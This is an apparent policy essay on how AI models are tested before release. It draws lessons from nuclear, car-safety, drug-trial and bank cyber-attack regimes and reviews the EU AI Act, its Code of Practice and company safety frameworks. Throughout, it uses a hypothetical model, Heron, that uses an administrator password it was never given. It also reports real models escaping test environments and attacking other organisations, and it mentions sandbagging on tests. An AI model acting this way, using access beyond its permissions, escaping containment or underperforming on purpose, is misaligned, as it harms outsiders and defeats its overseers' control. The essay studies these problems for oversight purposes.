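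The final rule is much narrower than the version NRC staff submitted in December 2016. That version would have required the strategies to work under the recalculated hazards, but in January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. Operators now have to protect the emergency equipment only against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's original design basis. The commissioners also removed separate requirements for staffing, communications and drills.

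The majority relied on the "Backfit Rule", which generally allows new demands on existing plants only if they are necessary for adequate protection or bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost. The majority thought the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection. It also said that the recalculated hazards included cautious assumptions and might exaggerate the real danger, and that the NRC could still deal with plants case by case.

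Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, called the decision "nonsensical" because it allowed plants to prepare for hazards calculated decades earlier. The other, Stephen Burns, pointed to "incontrovertible evidence" that some plants' design bases did not cover floods that the operators' own analyses had identified. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, made a similar objection in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019).

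The dissenters had the better argument on this point. Operators keep the emergency pumps for disasters worse than the plant was designed for, but a flood that severe could ruin pumps protected only up to the old flood level. The majority's case-by-case reviews could fix this at any given plant, but they wouldn't require other operators to do anything. Burns also noted that the industry had already done most of what the fuller rule would have required.

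The NRC's orders became binding a year after the accident, when regulators still knew relatively little. The hazard recalculations came later and drew on better information, but by then each new requirement had to pass a cost test, and the commission's membership had changed.

### Starting from the loss instead of the cause

AI developers can copy the approach of rule 50.155. The company can assume that Heron has an administrator's password and is misusing it, without listing every way Heron might have obtained it, such as from a log file or an email. It then measures how long staff take to notice, cancel the password and stop the model. If that takes ninety minutes and Heron can erase the server in ten, the company has found a serious weakness.

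This works less well for harms that can't be interrupted. A nuclear operator knows which functions it has to restore, since every reactor needs cooling and containment. If someone has already used Heron to learn how to make a dangerous virus, the developer has no function to restore. The model also doesn't stay on one site with its own emergency crew. Customers may run it on thousands of networks, and if a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't switch off the copies.

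The European exercise also had a fairly short list of causes to examine, and operators could look up past earthquakes and floods for each site. AI developers have no equivalent list. They also have no design basis, because they can't say in advance where customers will use a general-purpose model. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that developers in those industries usually test for predefined conditions, while AI companies watch for loosely defined ones. Without a stated boundary, a company can describe almost any failure as one it wasn't expected to prevent.

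### Crash tests that the law does not require

In the United States, a car maker certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards, and the government checks some of them afterwards. This is a declaration in the sense used earlier. The standards include crash tests in which the force on the dummies must not exceed a set limit. These tests are pass or fail, so a car gets no legal credit for doing better than the limit.

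The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, also publishes ratings, now given as one to five stars. When the ratings began in the late 1970s, the agency crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, while the legally required test was at 30. A crash at 35 involves about 36% more energy. The government later raised the required speed to 35 for tests with dummies wearing seat belts.

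The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, runs its own tests but has no power to keep a car off the road. It rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards that manufacturers use in advertising. In 1995 it began a test in which 40% of a car's front strikes a barrier. By 2012 almost every new model earned a good rating, so the test no longer helped buyers choose between them.

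In a 2009 study of vehicles with good frontal ratings, the institute found that *small-overlap* crashes accounted for nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats. In a small-overlap crash, only the outer edge of the car hits something, such as a tree or the corner of an oncoming car. The main beams that absorb the energy of a frontal crash lie further in, so the object misses them and can push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

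In August 2012 the institute introduced a test in which 25% of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. It first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, all of them legal to sell. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor.

Manufacturers responded by strengthening dozens of vehicle models, and good ratings became common within a few years. In 2016 the institute examined whether passengers had benefited too. It took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side.

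| Protection in the passenger-side test | Number of the seven SUVs |
|---|---|
| Good | 1 |
| Acceptable | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 |
| Poor | 1 |

A Toyota RAV4 performed worst, with the structure pushing up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. In a Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches. Both vehicles looked different on their two sides. Other models looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger less well than the driver, so inspecting the parts alone could not have revealed the problem.

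The institute tested only seven SUVs, and its measurements came from dummies and crushed metal, not injured passengers. It reported that more than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014, but this figure covers every kind of frontal crash and doesn't show how many died because the passenger side was weaker. The manufacturers' choice was partly defensible, because every moving car had a driver, many had no front passenger, and the institute itself had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if this meant improving more cars sooner.

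The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and for 2018 models it required a good or acceptable rating to win its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good rating.

### Could public ratings improve AI models?

A rating can reward a developer for doing better than the minimum, and an outside body can start one without waiting for a new law. For this to work, buyers need to know which model earned which grade. When MLCommons graded 13 models in 2024, it withheld their names, which was sensible for a preliminary test but meant the grades couldn't help or hurt any developer's reputation.

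Deciding what to rate is harder. The institute chose the small-overlap crash after finding in records of real accidents that it was injuring people. AI testers have no comparable count of harmful incidents and no agreed scenario to repeat. An organisation that rated Heron on stray passwords would give weight to a failure that six testers happened to find on their ninth day, and might draw the developer's attention away from a more common one.

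AI developers can also adapt to a published test much faster than car makers. Toyota had to change the structure of a car, but Heron's developer could train the model on repairs like those in the test. If Heron then left passwords in log files alone but still used ones it found in emails, the training would have fixed only the behavior that was tested, much as a car maker might protect only the driver.

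An AI rater therefore shouldn't wait four years to test other situations. It could publish the general rule, that a model must not use access it hasn't been given, and keep some of the test situations secret from the start. If Heron does well with log files but badly with emails, the rater can publish both scores, and the developer will know it has to fix more than the case it prepared for.

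## Medicines and cyber-attack exercises: exploration kept apart from proof

Researchers in a drug trial measure so many things, including deaths, symptoms, blood tests and side effects, that a few results will favour the drug by luck. Regulators therefore want the drug company to decide, before anyone sees the results, which measurements will count as proof that the drug works. The company can explore the rest of the data freely, but it can't expect approval based on what it finds there. Financial regulators, by contrast, make large banks go through simulated cyber-attacks but set no pass mark.

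### Primary, secondary and exploratory endpoints

An *endpoint* is an outcome that a trial measures, such as survival or freedom from pain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants companies to rank their endpoints by purpose, and its *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes three levels. *Primary* endpoints are the basis for concluding that the drug works. *Secondary* endpoints can show further benefits, but the company may formally test them only after the drug has succeeded on the primary ones. All other endpoints are *exploratory*, and researchers use them to look for new hypotheses and generally not to support conclusions.

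In some cancer trials, for example, the primary endpoint is how long patients live before their disease gets worse. Survival matters more to patients, but it is often a secondary endpoint because it takes longer to measure and depends partly on later treatments. A blood protein that might predict who benefits could be an exploratory endpoint.

In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, an FDA statistician says a drug that shows no effect on its primary endpoints "won't get approved". The law leaves more room for judgement, as it requires well-controlled studies from which one could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug works. The guidance on endpoints is not legally binding.

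The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline also meant for Europe and Japan, classifies trials as confirmatory or exploratory. In an exploratory trial, researchers can change the design as results come in and choose hypotheses based on the data. A single trial can have both confirmatory and exploratory parts if its plan clearly identifies each. Researchers should almost never redefine the primary endpoint after *unblinding*, when they learn which patients received the drug.

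### Why twenty comparisons mislead

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a company compares it with a placebo on 20 independent endpoints. At the usual 5% significance level, it has a 5% chance of appearing to differ from the placebo on any one endpoint. The chance that it appears to differ on none is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

That figure includes endpoints on which the drug looks harmful. The FDA counts only false results in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5% chance per endpoint, and puts the risk of at least one at about 22% for ten endpoints. For 20, it would be about 40%. Related endpoints, such as two measures of pain, usually raise the risk by less.

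Statisticians can correct for this in several ways, but the company has to choose one in advance. Suppose a trial has three endpoints with *p-values* of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing.) The Bonferroni method divides the 5% by the number of endpoints, so only a p-value below 0.0167 counts, and the company has shown one effect. With the fixed-sequence method, the company tests the endpoints in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It has shown two effects if it tests them in the order listed here, but none if it tests the third endpoint first. If the company could choose the method and order after seeing the results, it would choose the combination that let it claim two effects.

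AI developers can make the same mistake when they look for improvements. Suppose Heron's developer retrains the model and compares the old and new versions on 20 independent measures of behaviour, such as honesty and politeness. Even if the retraining changed nothing, the company has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement that it could announce.

### Proof needs a fresh test

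A drug company that sees a promising result on an exploratory endpoint can run a new trial with that endpoint as the primary one. If the drug is useless, the chance of at least one false positive among 20 exploratory endpoints is 64%. But the endpoint the company picks has only a 5% chance of giving another false positive in the new trial. The chance of being misled twice is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%.

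The new trial needs new patients, because analysing the old ones again would only reproduce the same chance results. Likewise, if Heron's developer suspects from exploratory tests that the new version of the model handles passwords better, it should write new repair tasks, settle the scoring rule in advance and run both versions on the tasks. People who don't know which version produced a transcript should do the scoring, as in a blinded drug trial.

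### Unexpected harm is a different matter

Drug regulators are strict about unplanned evidence that a drug works, but they don't let companies ignore unplanned evidence that it harms people. According to the FDA's 1998 guideline, missing a real harm is usually a greater concern in safety data than raising a false alarm. Companies should report every sign of possible toxicity they find while exploring the data. They can consider the number of comparisons when judging whether a harm is real, but not when deciding whether to report it. Researchers also generally need less evidence to stop a trial early for harm than for benefit.

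Heron's use of the stray password resembles an unexpected side effect. The developer can't dismiss it just because nobody had planned to look for passwords.

The same reasoning applies when a developer runs many threshold checks. If it checks Heron for 20 dangerous abilities, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. The Bonferroni method would lower that chance by making every check harder to trigger, but the developer would then miss more real dangers.

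The developer could instead run a fresh check after each alarm, but this would miss more dangerous models. If each check catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, requiring two alarms in a row catches it only 81% of the time. The developer should therefore keep the stronger safeguards on while it retests, and make the second check larger than the first.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

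AI developers worry that their models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Uplift* is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for uplift with a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

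The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them any techniques beyond laboratory safety. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the automated filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their primary endpoint in advance. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

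The models may still have helped. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

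After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) They put the chance of any improvement at about 85%. People with language models also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

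One result shows how easily an unproven effect can come to look established. Of the participants with language models, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was somewhat larger (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to language models "did improve" performance on this task. They may be right, since the group with language models also finished the task about six days earlier. But a drug company whose trial had failed on its primary endpoint could not make such a claim about a secondary one.

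The researchers were otherwise careful. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task by a factor of five after the trial but before unblinding, so they could not have picked the new limit to help either group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

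### What a threshold decision can take from the trial

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards if a trial showed a significant rise in completed workflows, the primary result would not have triggered them. A developer that wants to rule out uplift needs a different criterion. In drug safety, companies usually try to show that a drug is not unacceptably worse than an alternative. The FDA prefers confidence intervals to significance tests for this, and the company checks whether the whole interval lies within an acceptable limit.

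An AI developer could commit in advance to ruling out uplift only if the upper end of the interval is below some limit. The upper end here is 2.62, so the developer could rule out uplift with a limit of three times the normal success rate but not with a limit of two, and anyone who set the limit after reading the paper could get either answer.

The estimate of 1.4 can't prove that the models provide uplift, and its upper end of 2.62 can't safely rule out a larger effect. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the results, although the other statistical models they tried gave similar overall estimates. A developer can still reasonably use the estimate as grounds for caution and to plan a new trial, perhaps with more people and with progress through the steps as the primary endpoint. The developer would then have to explain how much partial progress matters, because someone who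 gets two steps further but never makes a virus hasn't become dangerous yet.

Neither result is much evidence about the models that companies release in late 2026. The trial used models from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Medical devices: improving the design, then testing it

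Medical device makers separate exploration from proof by doing them at different times. While designing an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, a company runs *formative* usability studies. It might ask five nurses to set up a prototype, notice that two misread the decimal point, and enlarge the display the next day. The company can change the pump, the tasks or the questions between sessions because it is trying to improve the design.

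Once the design is final, the company runs a *validation* study to support its application for approval. It decides in advance which tasks are critical, meaning a mistake could injure someone. It recruits people who resemble the pump's real users and gives them only the training real users would get. Staff don't help participants or adjust the pump during the study.

Regulators generally don't set a maximum number of mistakes for these studies. The company has to investigate each serious mistake and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it changes the pump to prevent a mistake, it usually has to test the change on new people.

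A validation study is a poor way to discover problems. If one nurse in ten would make a certain mistake, a study of fifteen nurses has a 21% chance of missing it. Even if none of the fifteen makes the mistake, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 18%. So the company relies on formative studies to find most problems first. But it can't offer those studies as proof, because it kept changing the pump until the nurses in them stopped making mistakes.

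Heron's developer can use its second team in the same way while it is still training Heron. The testers find a failure, the engineers retrain the model, and the testers try again. Before release, the company freezes the model and runs the threshold check on tasks that weren't used in this testing or retraining. If the engineers retrain Heron after the check, the company will have checked a different version from the one it releases.

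### Cyber-attacks that banks must undergo

In *threat-led penetration testing*, hired testers try to break into a financial firm. The European Commission (2025) defines it as a controlled test that imitates the methods of real attackers and is tailored to the firm. The testers attack the live systems that support the firm's critical services, so the firm learns whether its staff would notice a real intrusion.

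Britain's programme, CBEST, began in 2014. Under the Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, an exercise starts with choosing which services and systems to cover. A specialist company then gathers intelligence on who might attack the firm and how. Testers turn this into scenarios and carry out the attacks. Afterwards, the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses, and supervisors follow up. The guide's 2024 edition also recommends attacks that begin inside the network, as if from a disloyal employee, because defences there may be weaker. This is similar to assuming that Heron already has an administrator's password.

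The EU's version is called TIBER-EU. The European Central Bank explains in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) that a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" but will show everyone involved the firm's strengths and weaknesses. A public authority monitors the exercise throughout and checks that the firm conducts it "in the right spirit".

The exercise has nevertheless become compulsory for some firms. British regulators require it of firms that are important to the whole financial system, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Regulators decide which firms are important enough to be tested under it. Those firms must carry out a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. DORA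 and its technical standards are legally binding, while TIBER-EU is guidance on how to comply with them (ECB, 2025).

A bank doesn't fail the exercise if the attackers get in, but it can breach its duties by refusing to take part or by not dealing with what they found. Under DORA, it has to give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. The authority then attests that the bank carried out the test properly, but this attestation doesn't cover how secure the bank is.

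A pass mark would make little sense here. The scenarios differ from firm to firm, so one bank may keep its attackers out only because it faced an easier attack. A bank that could fail would also have a reason to hire less skilled attackers and to leave its weakest systems out of the test. Banks still have some reason to do this without a pass mark, because supervisors see the findings and may act on them. This is one reason the authority watches the whole exercise instead of only reading the report.

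### Attack exercises and checklists

In a checklist audit, an auditor checks whether a firm meets each requirement on a list, such as encrypting backups, installing updates within thirty days and removing the accounts of former employees. These audits are cheap, easy to compare across firms and good at catching known mistakes. But a firm can meet every requirement and still let an attacker in, for example because the help desk resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone.

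The results of the attack exercises also show why checklists are useful. American Banker reports that in their 2025 analysis of CBEST tests, British regulators found that firms often failed to keep their systems securely configured and lacked strong cryptography. A good checklist checks for both problems. Paying skilled attackers to find outdated settings is expensive, but they can show which of a bank's thousands of settings lets someone reach the payment system.

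Regulators publish lessons from CBEST every year for the whole financial sector, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). Yet after more than ten years of the programme, firms still had trouble with basic precautions. Firms may not be learning from each other's results, or large banks may just keep adding new systems in which people make the same mistakes. The published findings don't follow individual weaknesses from one test to the next, so readers can't use them to distinguish between these explanations.

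### "Mandatory" and "pass or fail" are separate choices

Some compulsory tests have a pass mark and some do not, and the same is true of voluntary tests.

| | With a pass mark | Without a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | The primary endpoint of a drug trial | An attack exercise at a large bank |
| Voluntary | The crash ratings a car needs for the US insurers' highest safety award | Boeing's loading of the 777 wing beyond the legal requirement |

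The same method can also be compulsory for one firm and voluntary for another. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes an exercise much like CBEST that firms are only "encouraged" to consider.

A mandatory test without a pass mark is attractive for AI because nobody knows what the pass mark should be, such as how many unauthorised logins a red team should be allowed to find in two weeks. A law could still require two weeks of testing by skilled testers with broad access to the model, along with a written report and a plan for fixing serious failures. The EU's Code of Practice already requires open-ended testing.

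However, a developer can meet a duty to search without searching seriously. Heron's developer could hire six people with no hacking experience, give them a narrow charter and truthfully report that they found nothing. Banking authorities guard against this by reviewing the plans and following the attack as it happens. An AI regulator would need staff who can tell a serious search from a token one, which is harder than comparing a score with a limit.

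A voluntary pass mark has the opposite weakness. Anyone can check whether Heron solved twelve exercises, but if no law requires the check, the company can raise the limit to fifteen before testing the next model. A legislature could prevent this by making the check mandatory, but that would also fix the method in law, and AI tests go out of date quickly. Experts from all eight fields that Microsoft consulted agreed that early choices in designing a system of tests are hard to undo later. It is therefore safer to require a search now and reserve pass marks for risks that testers already know how to measure.

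## What AI law and company policies require today

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to run both kinds of test but sets no pass mark for either. Developers choose their own limits and have to justify them. California also leaves the limits to developers. In Britain, a government institute tests models but does not decide whether developers may release them.

### The EU's AI Act

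The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale risks that come with the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 55* requires these companies to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks. The article's next point, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires companies to assess and mitigate such risks at EU level.

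If Heron were a model of this kind, its developer could count the forty hacking exercises as evaluation and the second team's two weeks as adversarial testing. But the article doesn't specify what score would be too high or what the developer should do about a stray password.

### How the Code of Practice turns results into a decision

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. A company can sign the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, or comply in some other way. The part on testing is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*.

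Before release, a company that has signed must identify the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The company then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the steps.

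To make that decision, the company defines *risk tiers*, another name for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. This second condition helps keep the checks from expiring, because the company has to add a higher tier once a model reaches the highest existing one. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

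The company must also keep a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the test, testers failing to bring out its full ability, and people getting around its safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise, it must withhold the model, restrict it or take it off the market, as necessary.

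This comes close to a threshold check, except that the company doesn't have to fix the pass mark before it sees the results. The company sets out its tiers in a policy document called a Framework, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It can update the Framework later if it records how and why. If Heron solved thirteen exercises, its developer could raise the limit to fifteen and record a justification. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, would receive the new version within five working days. That should discourage the most blatant changes, but a developer that already knows the score can easily write a plausible excuse.

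"Measurable" is also open to interpretation. Samwald and colleagues let companies estimate a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", but they don't explain how precise a tier has to be. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which has no published cutoff, is precise enough.

The Code is stricter about comparisons between models. A company can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must have gone through the full process, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. A model that skipped part of the process therefore shouldn't serve as the reference for the next one, which makes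 it harder for many small increases to add up unnoticed.

### Open-ended testing and outside testers under the Code

One sentence of the Code requires companies that have signed it to do open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". That sentence sets no minimum number of hours or testers, but a general provision on evaluation teams suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most methods, twice as long as Heron's second team had.

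The search also has to improve the company's understanding of a systemic risk it has already identified, so it is less open than it sounds. Such a search could have led testers to the stray password, because the Code lists misalignment with human intentions and disregard for the law among the tendencies that can lead to systemic risk. Testers exploring loss of control would have had a good reason to give Heron ordinary office jobs and see whether it kept to its permissions. But testers who spent the same four weeks on dramatic stories about rogue machines would also have met the requirement, and they might never have asked Heron to repair a server.

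The company must describe its tests in a Model Report to the AI Office. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random samples make it harder to show only flattering results, but they often miss rare failures. Heron used the password in three of the twenty runs with the most effective wording. Five transcripts drawn at random from those twenty would include none of the three about 40% of the time. Samwald and colleagues allow for this by also requiring any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a systemic risk.

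Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to a reference model or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If the company found nobody, it must treat the missing tests as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access for further research, again with an exception for similarly safe models.

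These outside evaluators cannot veto the company's decision. The company only has to report whether and how their work influenced it. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how qualified and independent the evaluators need to be.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

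The power to evaluate matters most for testing because it lets a public authority choose the test itself instead of relying on the developer's choice. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the AI Office may test a model to check whether a company complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts to do this, and a company that refuses them access can be fined. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers the technical side of access, which can extend to source code.

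The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions, one on safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other on copyright and training data.

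In early November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both already disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

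Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply, but a Commission official says it can apply if a model escapes from a test and this affects the EU market.

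If the experts are right, the Act requires companies to test for dangerous abilities but may not cover the harm those tests cause to outsiders. The Code, as written, is broader because it calls for companies to manage systemic risks during development as well as after release.

The dispute may soon lead to formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open them against both companies, perhaps in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

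In the questions reported so far, the Commission asks whether companies use outside testers, how they monitor their models and what they did after something went wrong. None of these questions is about whether a model scored too high on a test. Banking supervisors treat attack exercises in a similar way.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that ties dangerous abilities to safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds include CB-1, CB-2 and one for AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

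Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs "early warning evaluations", which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. The safety margin this provides is only as reliable as the company's guess about how fast the model will improve.

OpenAI's 2025 version also lists "research categories" that the company had not set thresholds for but meant to keep studying. One is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Such a list lets a developer record a concern it can't measure yet. Heron's developer could add the use of stray passwords to such a list the day after its testers found it, then move it to the threshold checks once someone had written a decent set of repair tasks.

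Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, they scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so a good part of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the science.

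The policies scored poorly on their provisions for both kinds of test. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They concentrated on preselected categories, such as weapons and hacking, and set out no process for detecting anything else. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which a threshold check depends on. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without any measurable condition.

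The result for unknown risks reflects what the policies promise, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may differ from practice. Some of these companies do look for unknown risks. Anthropic built Petri, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. The difference matters because a developer that explores a great deal but has not promised to can cut back when money or time runs short without breaking its own policy.

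They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development, and that several measure risk relative to their competitors. If Heron's developer measured risk this way, it could accept a score of thirteen because a rival had already released a model that solves fifteen. The rival could later use Heron to justify a score of seventeen.

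Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that its models are twice as safe as those of a company with 17%. The study marked the companies against an ideal they hadn't agreed to, using criteria based on a proposal that Siméon Campos (a co-author of the study) and others published earlier in 2025. The scoring also involved judgement, and companies have revised their policies since.

### METR's sample policy

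METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows what a stronger commitment to exploration could look like. METR wrote it in 2025 for a hypothetical developer, based it mostly on the third draft of the EU's Code, and warns that it is not METR's ideal policy.

METR's sample has a separate chapter on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red teaming, which the final Code covers in one sentence. In that chapter, the developer promises to look for unexpected abilities, new ways its models could cause large-scale harm, and better methods of elicitation. It also promises to bring in red teamers from universities, security research, civil society and the communities a model might affect, and to let them decide what to try.

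METR also lists what the developer will do with the findings:

- record them and work out what they mean for systemic risks
- include them in its risk assessments
- use them to improve later tests and safeguards
- share them with authorities and others where appropriate

In another chapter, METR allows exploratory tests to be less rigorous than the rest if the developer marks the results as preliminary, describes their limitations in its Model Report, follows them up with more rigorous tests, and does not use them as the only basis for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Heron's unauthorised logins would go into the Model Report as a preliminary finding, and the developer would then need to run a new, more rigorous test.

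The sample is vaguer about what happens to the release in the meantime. Including a finding in a risk assessment could mean adding a paragraph or delaying the model by two months. The last of the four conditions is sensible if a search has found nothing, but a manager in a hurry could use it to set aside a serious failure until somebody completes a more rigorous study. The policy would be safer if it applied this condition only to results that favour release.

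Good thresholds are hard to write, as METR's examples show. Its threshold for cyber-attacks is a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale normally associated with states, at no more than the cost of human experts. METR names two benchmarks a developer could use, but says that scores on them don't map clearly to real-world harm. It also offers a definition for harmful manipulation, but calls it vague.

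### California and the United Kingdom

California's law SB 53 makes a developer's promises legally binding. As Stelling and colleagues explain, large developers have to publish a policy on how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The policy is supposed to cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them and doesn't have to do any open-ended testing.

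A law that only enforces companies' promises gives their lawyers a reason to make them vaguer. Suppose Heron's developer publishes a promise to add safeguards if the model solves twelve of the forty exercises. If Heron solves thirteen and the company does nothing, anybody can see the violation. A competitor that has promised to "take appropriate measures" if a model becomes "significantly" dangerous is much harder to catch. The EU's demand for measurable tiers partly counteracts this incentive, provided the AI Office insists on it.

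The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does some of the most searching open-ended tests, such as its simulations of supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra. But it is a research body, not a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it issues no certificates and can't stop a release. When a developer announces that its model has been "tested by AISI", readers learn that a test took place but still need to find out what the institute found.

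### Is it too early for fixed limits?

Many people who work on AI testing would object to a law that sets pass marks now, because the measurements aren't good enough. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differ widely. A legislature that had fixed a limit in hours would have had to choose between them, and might then have needed years to amend the law. A bad limit can also do harm, because a model that scores just below it looks officially safe.

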